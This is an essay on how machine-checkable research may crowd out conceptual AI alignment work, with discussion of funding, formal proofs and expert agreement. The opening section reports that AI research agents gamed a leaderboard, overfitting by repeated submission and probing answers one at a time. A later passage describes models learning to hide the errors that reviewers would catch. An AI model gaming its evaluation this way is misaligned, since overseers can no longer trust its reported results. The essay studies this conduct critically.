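Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

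The 0.97 is probably too high. The agents could submit answers as often as they liked, so they could tune their methods to the test. Some tried many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score best. Others changed the answer to one question at a time and watched the score to learn which answer was correct. Anthropic says it disqualified the cheating it detected.

Results on new tasks are a better guide, and they were mixed. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about double the human result on code. Another method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the model worse on code. When the team tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues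 identify it as one that had scored 0.78. The team may therefore never have tested the best method at full scale.

Anthropic says that it chose a problem "unusually well-suited to automation" and that most alignment problems are not as neat. The researchers could calculate a score only because they already had the correct answers, which they hid from the agents. People supervising a system smarter than themselves wouldn't have those answers, so they couldn't calculate the score. Whether a small model teaching a larger one resembles people supervising such a system is a conceptual question. For example, a strong model may easily recognize a small model's random mistakes but learn to exploit the consistent mistakes that people make. The agents could have scored a perfect 1 without showing whether the two situations are alike.

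Agents have done worse on less well-defined research, such as the two open questions that Kirgis and colleagues gave them. Those questions may also have been harder in other ways, so the contrast supports Carlsmith's distinction but doesn't prove it.

### How automation could widen the gap

Suppose a project with a score and a conceptual project each take a year, and AI agents cut the scored project to one month and the conceptual one to nine. A researcher can now finish nine scored projects in the time one conceptual project takes. Anyone who needs results for the next grant application has a strong reason to choose the scored projects, even though AI has made both kinds of work faster.

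Wen and colleagues hope for the opposite, that handing well-specified problems to agents will free people to work on vaguer and riskier ones. The outcome depends on how researchers spend the time they save. Wen and colleagues also predict that designing evaluations will become the bottleneck, and they ask researchers to find measures that agents can reliably improve. If researchers follow that advice, they will spend much of the saved time making more questions scorable, leaving little for questions that can't be scored.

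Agents may also converge on the same ideas. When the nine copies of Claude started without separate research directions, they soon settled on a few approaches, such as having a model learn from its own answers. They still scored almost three times as high as the people did, so a funder looking only at the score might not have noticed the approaches they neglected.

More experiments also create more conceptual work, because somebody has to decide what they add up to. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new model isn't secretly pursuing goals of its own. Suppose the chance that the model has secret goals starts at 50% and each paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1%. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers show nothing, the chance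 is about 5%, or fifty times higher. An eleventh paper based on the same theory would hardly help, but an argument about whether the theory is true might help a great deal.

Agents could write that argument too, but Bowkis and colleagues doubt that people could rely on it. An agent trained on human approval learns to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice, so its remaining mistakes are the ones reviewers miss. Agents built from the same model may also share blind spots, in which case asking several of them for an opinion gives less reassurance than asking several people.

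Carlsmith thinks automated experiments could eventually help by showing which methods of judging research are effective. Developers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other specialties can reach those results with the model's help. They could also plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments and test whether AI assistance helps readers find them. Carlsmith admits that such tests are harder to set up for philosophy than for physics. Bowkis and colleagues propose similar experiments but point out that when nobody can judge the real task, there is no direct way to confirm that success on a substitute carries over to it. Even if Carlsmith is right, the experimental work comes first, and conceptual research could fall further behind in the meantime.

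### How alignment effort is divided

In all the available counts, conceptual work is a small part of the field. For one count, a language model classified all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences from 2019 to 2026, excluding the last conference of 2026. It labeled 2,328 of them as AI safety papers, and the share of such papers rose from 0.3% to 8.3%. The table shows some of the topics.

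| Topic | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 20% |
| Resistance to adversarial inputs | 298 | 13% |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 1% |
| Strategy and forecasting | 8 | 0.3% |
| Models deliberately trained to misbehave | 5 | 0.2% |

Agent foundations, the theory of what it means to have goals, make decisions and change one's mind, is the topic closest to conceptual alignment research. But conferences are a poor place to look for it, because a lot of alignment work appears only in blog posts and reports. For example, the search found only five studies of models trained to misbehave (last row), even though such studies are experimental and well known in the field.

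The conference data also suggest that newcomers account for most of the growth. Safety organizations or funders on the researchers' list backed five of the nine safety papers in 2019, but only 150 of the 954 the researchers could check in 2026. If most of the newcomers were machine learning researchers who kept doing experiments, the conceptual share would shrink without anyone leaving conceptual work. That would be neither crowding out nor the process that Alice and Bob illustrate.

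A count of staff shows a similar pattern. An estimated 620 people worked full time at technical safety organizations in 2025, including 122 at organizations classified under interpretability and eight at those classified under agent foundations. But the count puts each organization in only one category, so all 40 people counted at Anthropic fall under interpretability. The total also depends heavily on who is counted. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* counts more than 500 people working on a single activity, improving models by adjusting their outputs, which includes much of the routine training at AI companies.

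The same review lists 34 papers on tests of AI capabilities and 10 on agent foundations. By its own account, it mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", so it probably undercounts the research most at risk of neglect.

Less information is available about funding. Among the conference papers, 120 credit the foundation Open Philanthropy, and no other philanthropic funder is credited in more than ten. One foundation's preferences could therefore influence the whole field, but the count doesn't show how it divided its grants between conceptual and other work. A survey could test Wentworth's claim more directly by asking researchers which problems they think matter most, which ones they work on and why the two differ.

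Conceptual work may also have shrunk because it progressed slowly. By the same staff estimates, 18 people worked at agent foundations organizations before 2024, ten of them at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which pioneered the subject. MIRI ended that research in 2024 and turned to advocacy. A commenter on Wentworth's post whom MIRI had once supported wrote that many people took MIRI's pessimism to mean that every approach of that kind had failed. Another pointed out that many leading agendas of 2018 had made little progress since, and thought sticking with a doomed approach had probably done as much harm as streetlighting.

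Leaving conceptual research was sensible if it had a fair chance and produced little. But the field had only 18 people, and their slow progress doesn't show what a larger group could have done.

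## The argument that cheap verification widens what research can address

Defenders of machine checking can answer most of the worries so far by arguing that it increases the total amount of research effort. Those worries assume that the total is fixed, so that more work on checkable questions leaves less for the others. Machine checking lets strangers work together, makes new kinds of argument checkable, saves experts' time and forces people to define their terms. If the defenders are right, even conceptual research could gain from it, although no program can check that research directly.

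### Collaboration between strangers

Mathematicians usually collaborate in groups of fewer than ten, and they often know one another and check one another's work. In a much larger group, nobody can read everything, and members can't tell whose arguments to trust. In September 2024 Terence Tao started a project to test whether the proof checker Lean could replace personal trust. *The Equational Theories Project* describes how more than fifty people, some without graduate training in mathematics, answered 22 million small questions in about seven months.

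The questions are about magmas. A magma is a set with an operation, written ◇, that combines any two elements into one. Rock-paper-scissors is a magma if combining two moves gives the winning move, and combining a move with itself gives the same move. The order doesn't matter, so x ◇ y = y ◇ x always holds. But the grouping does matter:

(rock ◇ paper) ◇ scissors = paper ◇ scissors = scissors

rock ◇ (paper ◇ scissors) = rock ◇ scissors = rock

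This example proves that the law x ◇ y = y ◇ x does not imply the law x ◇ (y ◇ z) = (x ◇ y) ◇ z. The project took the 4,694 simplest laws, which use the operation at most four times, and asked whether the first law implies the second for every ordered pair, a total of 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions. Earlier work had compared 60 laws.

Contributors could use any method. Some wrote proofs by hand, and others ran automated theorem provers, older programs that search for proofs without a language model. Every contribution had to pass Lean's check before it counted. Most questions needed no separate proof, because if law A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C, and a single magma can refute thousands of implications. Contributors formalized 10,657 implications and 586,925 refutations, and programs outside Lean worked out the rest.

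About 37% of the implications turned out to be true. Trying every magma with up to four elements refuted 96% of the false ones, but about two dozen needed special constructions. The hardest took several months and over 4,000 lines of Lean, which several people wrote together. Many of the contributors' informal proofs contained serious errors. In earlier open collaborations, called Polymath projects, human moderators reviewed the contributions, but they could not have done so at this scale.

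Lean checks a proof from an AI system in the same way. The public language models of 2024 and 2025 contributed little to the project, but models can now supply whole arguments. *From Formulation to Articulation* (Tian and Narayanan, 2026) describes an example from information theory, the mathematics of communication. The Courtade–Kumar conjecture holds that if you may ask one yes-or-no question about a string of bits, and want the answer to reveal as much as possible about a noisy copy of the string, no question does better than asking for the value of one bit in the string. In September, Mahdavifar and Beirami published a proof that AI had produced under their direction, and they later linked to a Lean version. Anyone who has checked the formal statement can accept the theorem without trusting the model or the researchers.

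Tao's project still relied on trust in its maintainers, who reviewed the definitions, the statements and the software around Lean. The organizers chose the topic partly because it suited crowds and computers. The topic split into small independent pieces, needed only a few simple definitions, and let everyone see how many questions remained. By contrast, no system can automatically check and accept a newcomer's idea about what AI alignment requires. Machine checking can make much larger questions answerable and let more people work on them, but this project is evidence of that only for questions that were already checkable.

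### Checking more than mathematics

The range of checkable questions can also grow. OEIS Open could include general theorems by asking for Lean proofs instead of mathematical objects. Rubric rewards can cover even more questions, but the models that apply them are less reliable than a verifier.

*Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov, 2026) proposes using Lean to check whole scientific analyses. A scientist asks a question, and an AI agent proposes a mathematical model, states the assumptions it needs and proves an answer from them. Lean checks the proof. The scientist reads only the assumptions and conclusions, then approves them or asks the agent to revise them.

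They tried this on four questions with two agents, one based on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the other on GPT-6.1 Sol. Both answered all four correctly.

| Question | What the scientist had to judge | Lines read, Claude | Lines read, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the next ball from a box be black? | The likely mix of balls, and whether drawn balls go back | 23 of 363 | 24 of 289 |
| How many fish live in a lake? | How surveys relate to the real population | 97 of 428 | 39 of 207 |
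| When should a cook salt heating water so that it boils soonest? | Heat supply, heat loss and amount of salt | 41 of 329 | 27 of 273 |
| When will coffee cool to 60 °C? | The cup, the room and the law of heat loss | 25 of 115 | 16 of 273 |

In the first question, someone has drawn ten balls from a box of 50, and all ten are black. Across similar boxes, the share of black balls averages 75%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If the number of black balls per box follows a beta-binomial distribution, a common assumption, the next ball has about an 82% chance of being black if the drawn balls stay out of the box, and about an 84% chance if each ball goes back before the next draw. Lean would accept a correct proof of either answer, so the scientist has to know which one matches how the balls were drawn.

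The scientist read only about 13% of the lines, but that figure overstates the time saved. Suppose a formal argument has 300 lines, 30 of which are assumptions and conclusions. If judging one of those takes ten minutes and checking any other line takes one, Lean saves 270 minutes out of 570, a little under half. Formal proofs are also much longer than ordinary ones. A physicist could work out how coffee cools in half a page, which might be quicker to read than 25 lines of Lean. Medvedev and colleagues didn't make this comparison or plant bad assumptions to see whether a reviewer would notice. Their questions were also small, and the fish data came from a simple simulation.

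A larger problem is that Lean only derives conclusions from assumptions, whereas scientists usually argue from observations to a theory. As Medvedev and colleagues explain, no amount of data proves such a theory unless someone adds a further assumption, such as a probability model. Two biologists who disagree about how many fish a survey misses could each write a proof that Lean accepts but arrive at different totals. Machine checking would rule out errors in their reasoning and show exactly where they disagree, but they would still need evidence or judgment to decide who was right.

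### Time for questions and meaning

If a program can determine whether results are correct, experts could spend the time saved on choosing questions and working out what the answers mean. In *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?*, Avigad (2026) objects to the idea that AI for mathematics means having AI prove theorems, and argues for a broader and more optimistic view. If proving theorems is only part of mathematics, proofs that take less work should leave more time for the rest.

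But Avigad, a professor of mathematics and philosophy at Carnegie Mellon University, also describes why mathematicians may not spend the time they save on thinking. Teaching, reviewing and committee work already take up much of the time they would like to spend absorbed in a problem. People also find it harder to keep working on a question when ChatGPT can answer it almost at once. Some of the saved time also goes into supervising the AI. *From Solvers to Research* mentions that Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, uses AI to speed up routine work but checks its output independently.

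Tian and Narayanan's survey shows that people still choose the questions, at least in information theory. They classified 24 recent results that involved AI, and a person had formulated or selected the question in every case. None fell into their categories for questions that AI had refined or originated. However, they chose the cases as illustrations and relied on what researchers disclosed, and some researchers might not admit that AI had posed their question. Several of the results also settled well-known conjectures, one from 2004, that somebody had already judged worth asking. The survey is therefore no evidence that people now spend more time thinking about questions.

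Some of the effort went into answering the same question repeatedly. Within a few weeks, three groups of researchers and OpenAI's model each produced a proof of the Courtade–Kumar conjecture. The proofs use different methods, so mathematicians may learn more from several than from one, but this is not what people usually mean when they talk about freeing experts to ask better questions.

Correctness wasn't always settled either. For nine of the 24 results, Tian and Narayanan couldn't establish who, if anyone, had checked the reasoning. In another case, a result about a channel that randomly deletes bits, AI agents had audited one another's work, and the author admitted not fully understanding the proof. Programs had checked the numerical parts but not the argument that connected them to the theorem.

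Saved time can also disappear into a larger number of papers. Suppose an expert needs c hours to check whether a paper is correct and m hours to judge whether it matters. A verifier removes the first task. If the number of papers then grows by a factor of k, the expert's total reading time changes from c + m to k·m for each paper there used to be. The expert saves time only if

k < 1 + c/m

Suppose machines take over checking correctness, while experts still judge importance. If checking a paper took experts six hours and judging its importance takes two, the number of papers can quadruple before experts spend as much time reviewing as they did before. If checking took two hours and judging takes six, growth of a third uses up the saving. Experts therefore save the least time in fields where the hard part is judging what a result means, and this is where conceptual research most needs their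 attention.

Submissions to arXiv show how quickly k can grow. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions took eight years to double, then nearly doubled again in two. With k = 2, experts save time only if checking correctness used to take up more than half of their reading time.

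The September 2026 papers also generated almost 9,000 support tickets for arXiv's staff and volunteer moderators. On 1 October arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, which Boboris calls a stopgap. theHigherGeometer notes that rejected papers count toward the limit but papers that a co-author submits do not. A group of four could therefore still post eight papers a month, and the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around the limit by taking turns.

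Submissions rose again in October, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4.4% more than in September, while growth over the previous two years averaged about 2.8% a month. One month is too short to judge the cap, because submissions might have grown even faster without it. Avasthi (2026) objects that how much science enters the record now depends on how much time volunteers have. The objection to the policy is reasonable, but volunteers would be short of time without it too.

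These figures reflect easier writing more than easier checking, since most arXiv papers come without a formal proof. Formal proofs would save reviewers some work, but *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* raises the possibility that mathematicians will increasingly have to interpret and validate what machines produce.

### Making vague ideas precise

Writing a formal definition can show people that they don't know exactly what they mean. Avigad's title refers to an 1888 essay in which the mathematician Richard Dedekind asked what numbers are. He started with the number 1 and an operation that gives the next number, and required that these two generate all the numbers freely.

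Each part of that requirement rules something out. The hours on a clock start at 1 and each has a next hour, but 12 leads back to 1, so the hours aren't freely generated. If we add 1½, 2½, 3½ and so on to the ordinary numbers, every number still has a next one, but counting from 1 never reaches the new ones.

Dedekind then proved that any two systems that satisfy the definition have the same structure. You can match the 1 in one system with the 1 in the other, then the next number in each, and so on. Every number gets exactly one partner, because counting reaches every number and never returns to an earlier one. Mathematicians therefore didn't have to settle what numbers really are, since any system that satisfies the definition will do.

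Dedekind managed this without a computer, so the benefit comes from precision rather than from easy checking. But a proof assistant makes precision compulsory. In the example of the balls, a short derivation in words may convince a reader without mentioning how boxes vary or what happens to the balls after each draw, but anyone turning it into a Lean proof has to state both.

A precise definition can still describe the wrong thing. Dedekind could test his definition against numbers that people already knew how to use. Alignment researchers have no such standard for an AI system that accepts correction, but they can learn from a definition that fails. For example, the agent that was indifferent to its off button had no reason to repair the button. Lean could check a proof of that, and the result gives researchers a reason to reject indifference as a definition. This is progress on whether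 a definition describes the right thing, which no program can check.

### When the two kinds of work help each other

In the multitask model, more checkable work increases hard-to-verify work if γ is negative and reduces it if γ is positive. The off button example suggests that one way for γ to be negative is for a checked result to bear on a choice people still have to make. A thousand routine lemmas about a definition that nobody doubts would use up time without improving anyone's judgment.

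Automated methods that take little computing time can also settle easy cases and leave people free to work on hard ones. In the Equational Theories Project, the search through small magmas took only 165 hours of processor time, and contributors could then concentrate on implications that needed new ideas. But the order in which results arrive can affect which ideas people develop. For one law, contributors developed a sophisticated theory before anyone found finite counterexamples that made it unnecessary. If a computer had found the counterexamples first, nobody would have developed the theory. The project's report suggests that using theorem provers early may also have settled some questions before anyone could find a more interesting proof.

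Researchers also need a reason to spend the time they save on hard-to-verify work. Tian and Narayanan think credit for formulating questions and explaining results may become more important as discovery becomes automated. If universities keep rewarding mainly the number of results, researchers will probably use the time to produce more results.

To measure whether the two kinds of work help each other, someone would have to record how researchers spend their time, because paper counts don't measure this. A funder could offer mathematicians expert help with Lean and decide by lottery who gets it first. Suppose everyone starts at 10 hours a week on questions and definitions, and a year later the winners spend 12 and the others 11. The help has then added one hour a week, which suggests that γ is negative. If the winners instead spend 9, the help has reduced that time by two hours a week. Experts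 who don't know who won would also have to judge the questions and definitions, because more hours don't guarantee better ones.

A lottery among individuals would miss part of the effect of volume, because everyone in the field has to deal with the extra papers the winners write. The funder could avoid this by choosing whole subfields at random and recording how many hours people in each spend reading and reviewing others' work.

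## Ways to protect research that machines cannot check

Funders and universities can change how they distribute money and whom they hire without waiting for such an experiment, and researchers can look for better ways to judge arguments that no program can check. The best evidence so far concerns funding.

### Long grants

A short grant discourages risky work even when the whole committee likes the work. Suppose a biologist can spend three years on a safe project that is sure to produce a result worth 1, or on a bold one with a 30% chance of a result worth 5. The bold project is worth more on average (1.5), but if one failure ends the funding, it also carries a 70% risk of closing the lab. If the funder allows one failure, the biologist can try two bold projects, and the lab closes only if both fail, a risk of 49%.

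*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) studies the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a funder that tolerates early failure. HHMI supports American life scientists for five years at a time, lets them change direction and is lenient at the first review. Scientists who depend on the National Institutes of Health face shorter cycles, promise specific results in advance and can lose their funding if a project fails. The economists followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 and compared them with 393 winners of other early-career awards (the Pew, Searle, Beckman, Packard and Rita Allen scholarships, according to Slate). They gave more weight to winners whose earlier careers were similar to those of the HHMI scientists.

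The HHMI scientists published 39% more papers than the comparison predicted, and 96% more papers among the 1% most cited. They also published 35% more flops, or papers cited less than any of their earlier work. The extra flops are evidence that HHMI did more than pick rising stars, who should have flopped less often.

HHMI also funds its scientists generously, so its patience may not be the only reason for their success. Their experiments could eventually show whether a bold idea was right, but an alignment theorist could spend ten well-funded years on an argument without anyone finding out whether it is correct.

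### Reserved budgets

A reserved budget rewards hard-to-verify work directly. In the model of one researcher with two kinds of work, raising b, the reward for checkable work, leaves hard-to-verify work unchanged if v, the reward for hard-to-verify work, rises by γ times as much. With γ = 0.5, raising b from 1 to 1.5 halves hard-to-verify work. A funder can restore it by also raising v from 1 to 1.25, and checkable work still grows from 0.67 to 1.17. If the two kinds of work help each other, the funder doesn't need to pay extra to protect hard-to-verify work.

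Once there is money for conceptual work, somebody has to decide which projects qualify, and researchers have a reason to describe checkable projects as conceptual.

The Alignment Project, a fund launched in 2025 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its partners, supports research that can be hard to classify as machine-checkable or not. Griffin (2026), in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*, says the projects range across mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science, and *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project* calls the research agenda "surprisingly theoretical / broad". According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the first round gave over £27 million to over 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million that averaged about £450,000. Griffin reports more than 800 applications, so roughly one in 13 succeeded.

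But theoretical work isn't always hard to verify, since Lean could check a theorem in learning theory. The totals also don't show how much money went to questions no program can check. The fund's backers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, so Wentworth's worry that AI companies favor convenient theorists could apply. However, a government institute runs the fund, and outside experts advise it.

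The fund is also closed to new applications. Griffin expected a second round in the summer of 2026, but UK AISI now considers a similar program unlikely this year. It plans other academic grants. Funding this uncertain makes it impossible to plan five years of work on a conceptual problem.

### Partial lotteries

In a partial lottery, reviewers reject the proposals they consider unsound, and the funder draws the winners at random from the rest. This should help unusual work, since evaluators in the American university's experiment on grant proposals gave highly novel ones lower scores. Suppose 60 of 100 proposals pass, ten of them very unusual, and there is money for 12. If reviewers would rank all ten outside the top 12, funding the highest-ranked proposals would leave them all out, while a lottery would fund two of them on average.

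The Health Research Council of New Zealand has awarded its Explorer Grants by lottery since 2013, and the Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots when its panels can't choose between proposals. There is little evidence yet on whether lotteries lead to better research, but they make the question easier to study. Winners and losers differ only by chance, so a funder could ask experts to compare their work ten years later. But a lottery can't help unusual proposals that reviewers reject in the first round.

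### Changing how committees judge people

Since 2012, the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment has recommended that institutions not judge scientists by the impact factors of the journals they publish in. Members of the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment, which grew out of a 2022 European agreement, promise to rely mainly on expert judgment and to use numbers only to support it. Both reforms should help novel papers, which tend to appear in journals with lower impact factors.

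But an institution can sign without changing anything, and there is little good evidence that signing affects hiring. To find out, someone would have to do a study like Butler's of Australia, comparing how hiring changed at universities that signed and at similar ones that didn't.

Mathematicians have a more urgent reason to change, because AI can now write the papers that committees used to count. One respondent in *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026) asked how a committee will recognize a smart candidate if AI can replicate the candidate's papers.

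Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, propose that departments rely more on talks, discussion and oral examination, and stop treating papers alone as decisive evidence of ability. They add that a theorem should count the same whether or not AI did much of the work, and that a thesis need not contain the first proof of anything. These changes would weaken the pull toward checkable questions, because a candidate who had an AI agent prove thirty easy theorems would gain little from them if interviewers asked why the theorems mattered.

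The reason for oral evaluation, according to *The Dialectical Theorem* (Koberda and Kontorovich, 2026), is that a well-written proof is no longer nearly perfect evidence that its author understood it. Kontorovich estimates that mastering a deep piece of mathematics takes three to five years, and that a job talk reveals in three to five minutes when a speaker hasn't done so. *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI* (2026) suggests asking students why a definition is natural and what breaks if they drop a condition. For example, a student presenting Dedekind's definition of the natural numbers could answer the second question by explaining that, without one of the conditions, the hours on a clock would also fit the definition.

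Both mathematicians see a risk that interviewers will reward confidence, social ease or a native speaker's eloquence, and Koberda fears that a handful of people could become the arbiters of "taste". Kontorovich replies that departments that hire for the wrong reasons will eventually fall in the rankings. That could take decades, and the rankings might depend on the same people's taste. Koberda suggests transparent standards and several evaluators, but admits that this is vague.

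The mathematics department of Moscow State University used oral entrance exams to keep out Jewish applicants and others it didn't want. *Jewish Problems* (Khovanova and Radul, 2011) collects problems that examiners gave these applicants, which were different from everyone else's. Each had a simple solution that was very hard to find, which protected the department from complaints. Anyone could check the answers, but nobody could detect the unfairness by checking them one at a time, because it lay in who got which question. Giving all candidates comparable questions and recording the exams would help.

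Conversation also takes a lot of time. If three mathematicians spend two hours with each of 300 applicants, they use 1,800 hours. If they see only the best 15, they use 90 hours, but they first have to choose those 15 some other way, and the quickest is to look at the applicants' lists of papers.

Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), which summarizes an October meeting of 32 mathematicians, concedes that reforms like these may temporarily increase the burden on faculty. It urges departments to reward more kinds of scholarly work. Tao had made a similar suggestion at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July, pointing out that nobody gets a medal for peer review (Freiberger and Thomas, *ICM 2026*, 2026).

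Other institutions are at an earlier stage. The UK's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences names research assessment as a priority in a report quoted in Tao's *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world* (2026). The organizers of FOCS, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, are asking researchers how the conference should change, according to the introduction to Braverman's essay. All this is too recent for anyone to have measured its effect on which problems people choose.

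### How far experts agree

Interviews and grant panels rely on experts being able to tell good work from bad when it is hard to verify. If they can't, a protected budget goes to whatever the panel likes. Several groups have recently measured how well experts agree, mostly to test AI systems.

In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 look for counterexamples to definitions of 20 everyday concepts. The two researchers and three philosophy graduate students then judged 60 of the counterexamples. All five accepted a stressed professional poker player as a counterexample to the definition of a game as an activity done for fun, since the player isn't having fun but poker is still a game. They disagreed about whether a mother who says "You left the milk out again" is accusing her child of something wrong.

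Any two of the five agreed on between 57% and 78% of the items. This is less impressive than it sounds, because people who guess also agree some of the time. The raters accepted 32% of the counterexamples on average, and two people who each accepted 32% at random would agree 0.32² + 0.68² = 56% of the time. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

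A pair that agrees on 68% of the items has a kappa of about (0.68 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) = 0.27, where 1 would be perfect agreement. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) and *PRBench* (2025) found that experts do better on narrower judgments.

| What the experts judged | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a counterexample defeats a definition (Drucker and Mahowald) | 57–78% | 0.10–0.38 |
| Whether a sentence in an argument about surgery is flawed (*FindTheFlaws*) | 80% | 0.58 |
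| Whether an answer meets one item on a professional rubric (*PRBench*) | – | 0.59 |

In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) tried to improve agreement on philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. They propose that people can agree on whether an argument is good even if they disagree about its conclusion.

One of their examples is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. It runs that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. According to one critique, the first premise already contains an "ought". This is wrong because the premise is only about what somebody believes, and three experts gave the critique 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1. Another critique places the "ought" in the second premise, since calling all her beliefs true endorses the moral ones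 too. It got 0.95, 1 and 1. Claude Opus 4 gave the mistaken critique 0.9.

To measure agreement, four to six experts separately rated critiques from a set of 52, then discussed them for seven or eight hours. On a scale where 0 means identical ratings, their first ratings differed from the group's final average by 0.08 to 0.13, and their final ratings by 0.06 to 0.07. GPT-5's ratings differed by 0.17. Only three large disagreements remained after the discussion. Many of the others had arisen because the experts read a text differently or expected different amounts of detail.

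These figures are encouraging but somewhat inflated. The final average includes each expert's own ratings, and four of the six raters work together at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, so they may share blind spots. The discussion alone took half an hour to an hour of expert time per critique.

### Putting a score on conceptual reasoning

By August 2026 the collection had grown to 1,461 critiques. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (2026), Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues combined it with two other tests to form an index. The critiques count for 60% of the index. Epoch AI explains that a model's score on them is the correlation between its ratings and the experts', times 100. Because experts disagree, even an excellent judge would probably score about 85. With full marks on the other two tests, the highest realistic score on the whole index is therefore about 91 (0.6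 × 85 + 0.4 × 100). Claude Opus 5 did best, with 73.6, and scores had risen fairly steadily since late 2024.

That is some reassurance for anyone who fears that AI will speed up only the alignment research that machines can check. But the other 40% of the index comes from questions a program can mark. One test is multiple choice. The other checks whether a model's answers are consistent, for example whether it ever rates "A and B" as more probable than A, though consistent answers can still be wrong.

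Expert ratings can also train a cheaper judge. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes doing this with Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model. One test included critiques that an expert had scored at 0.1 or below. Before training, the model scored 29% of the machine-written ones and 10% of the human-written ones at 0.9 or above. After training, it scored none of them that high. A judge like this could help an editor sort through many conceptual papers. Goodhart's law could also apply to the judge, and the researchers expect that models trained to get high scores from it would find ways to exploit it.

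Another way to test an argument is to have someone attack it and let the author respond. Drucker and Mahowald's experiment suggests that this soon stops helping, at least when models do it. Over 50 rounds of counterexample and repair, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95, but accuracy stopped improving after about two rounds. The share of counterexamples that Claude Opus 4.5 judged valid fell from 48% to 9%. It accepted about twice as many as people did, so the true shares are probably lower. Answering every objection can make a paper longer without making it better, so an editor still has to decide which objections matter.

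Formal debates have a different problem, because a skilled debater can make the better impression with the weaker case. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues set a language model against 20 experienced debaters in 100 debates. Five people rated each debate, and ratings like these measure who made the better impression.

### Sheltering weak work and insiders

Critics can reasonably object that protecting research from checks also protects bad research and the people already in charge. Newcomers to the Equational Theories Project didn't need anyone to vouch for them because a computer checked their proofs, but a newcomer with a conceptual argument needs a sympathetic expert.

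A reserved budget doesn't answer this objection, and strengthens it if the same few people always hand out the money. Long grants address the concern about weak work, but only if the funder is willing to stop paying at the end. Lotteries do little about weak work but are better at limiting insiders' advantage, since a famous name can't improve a proposal's odds after the first round. Interviews expose people who don't understand their own papers, but they favor those who talk like the interviewers.

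Rating arguments without knowing who wrote them could help with both problems. Cooper and colleagues hid the source of each critique, although raters could often tell when a model had written it. A funder could ask every applicant for a short argument, have three experts rate it blind, and choose winners by lottery from the applicants whose arguments pass. Winners would get five years of funding, after which outside critics would attack their work.

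The first step would be cheap. Rating a short text took Cooper and colleagues 5 to 15 minutes, so three ratings for each of 800 applications would take at most about 600 hours. At £100 an hour, that would cost £60,000, or 0.2% of what the Alignment Project gave out. Finding raters would be harder, because in a field as small as agent foundations, anyone expert enough to judge an argument would probably recognize its author.
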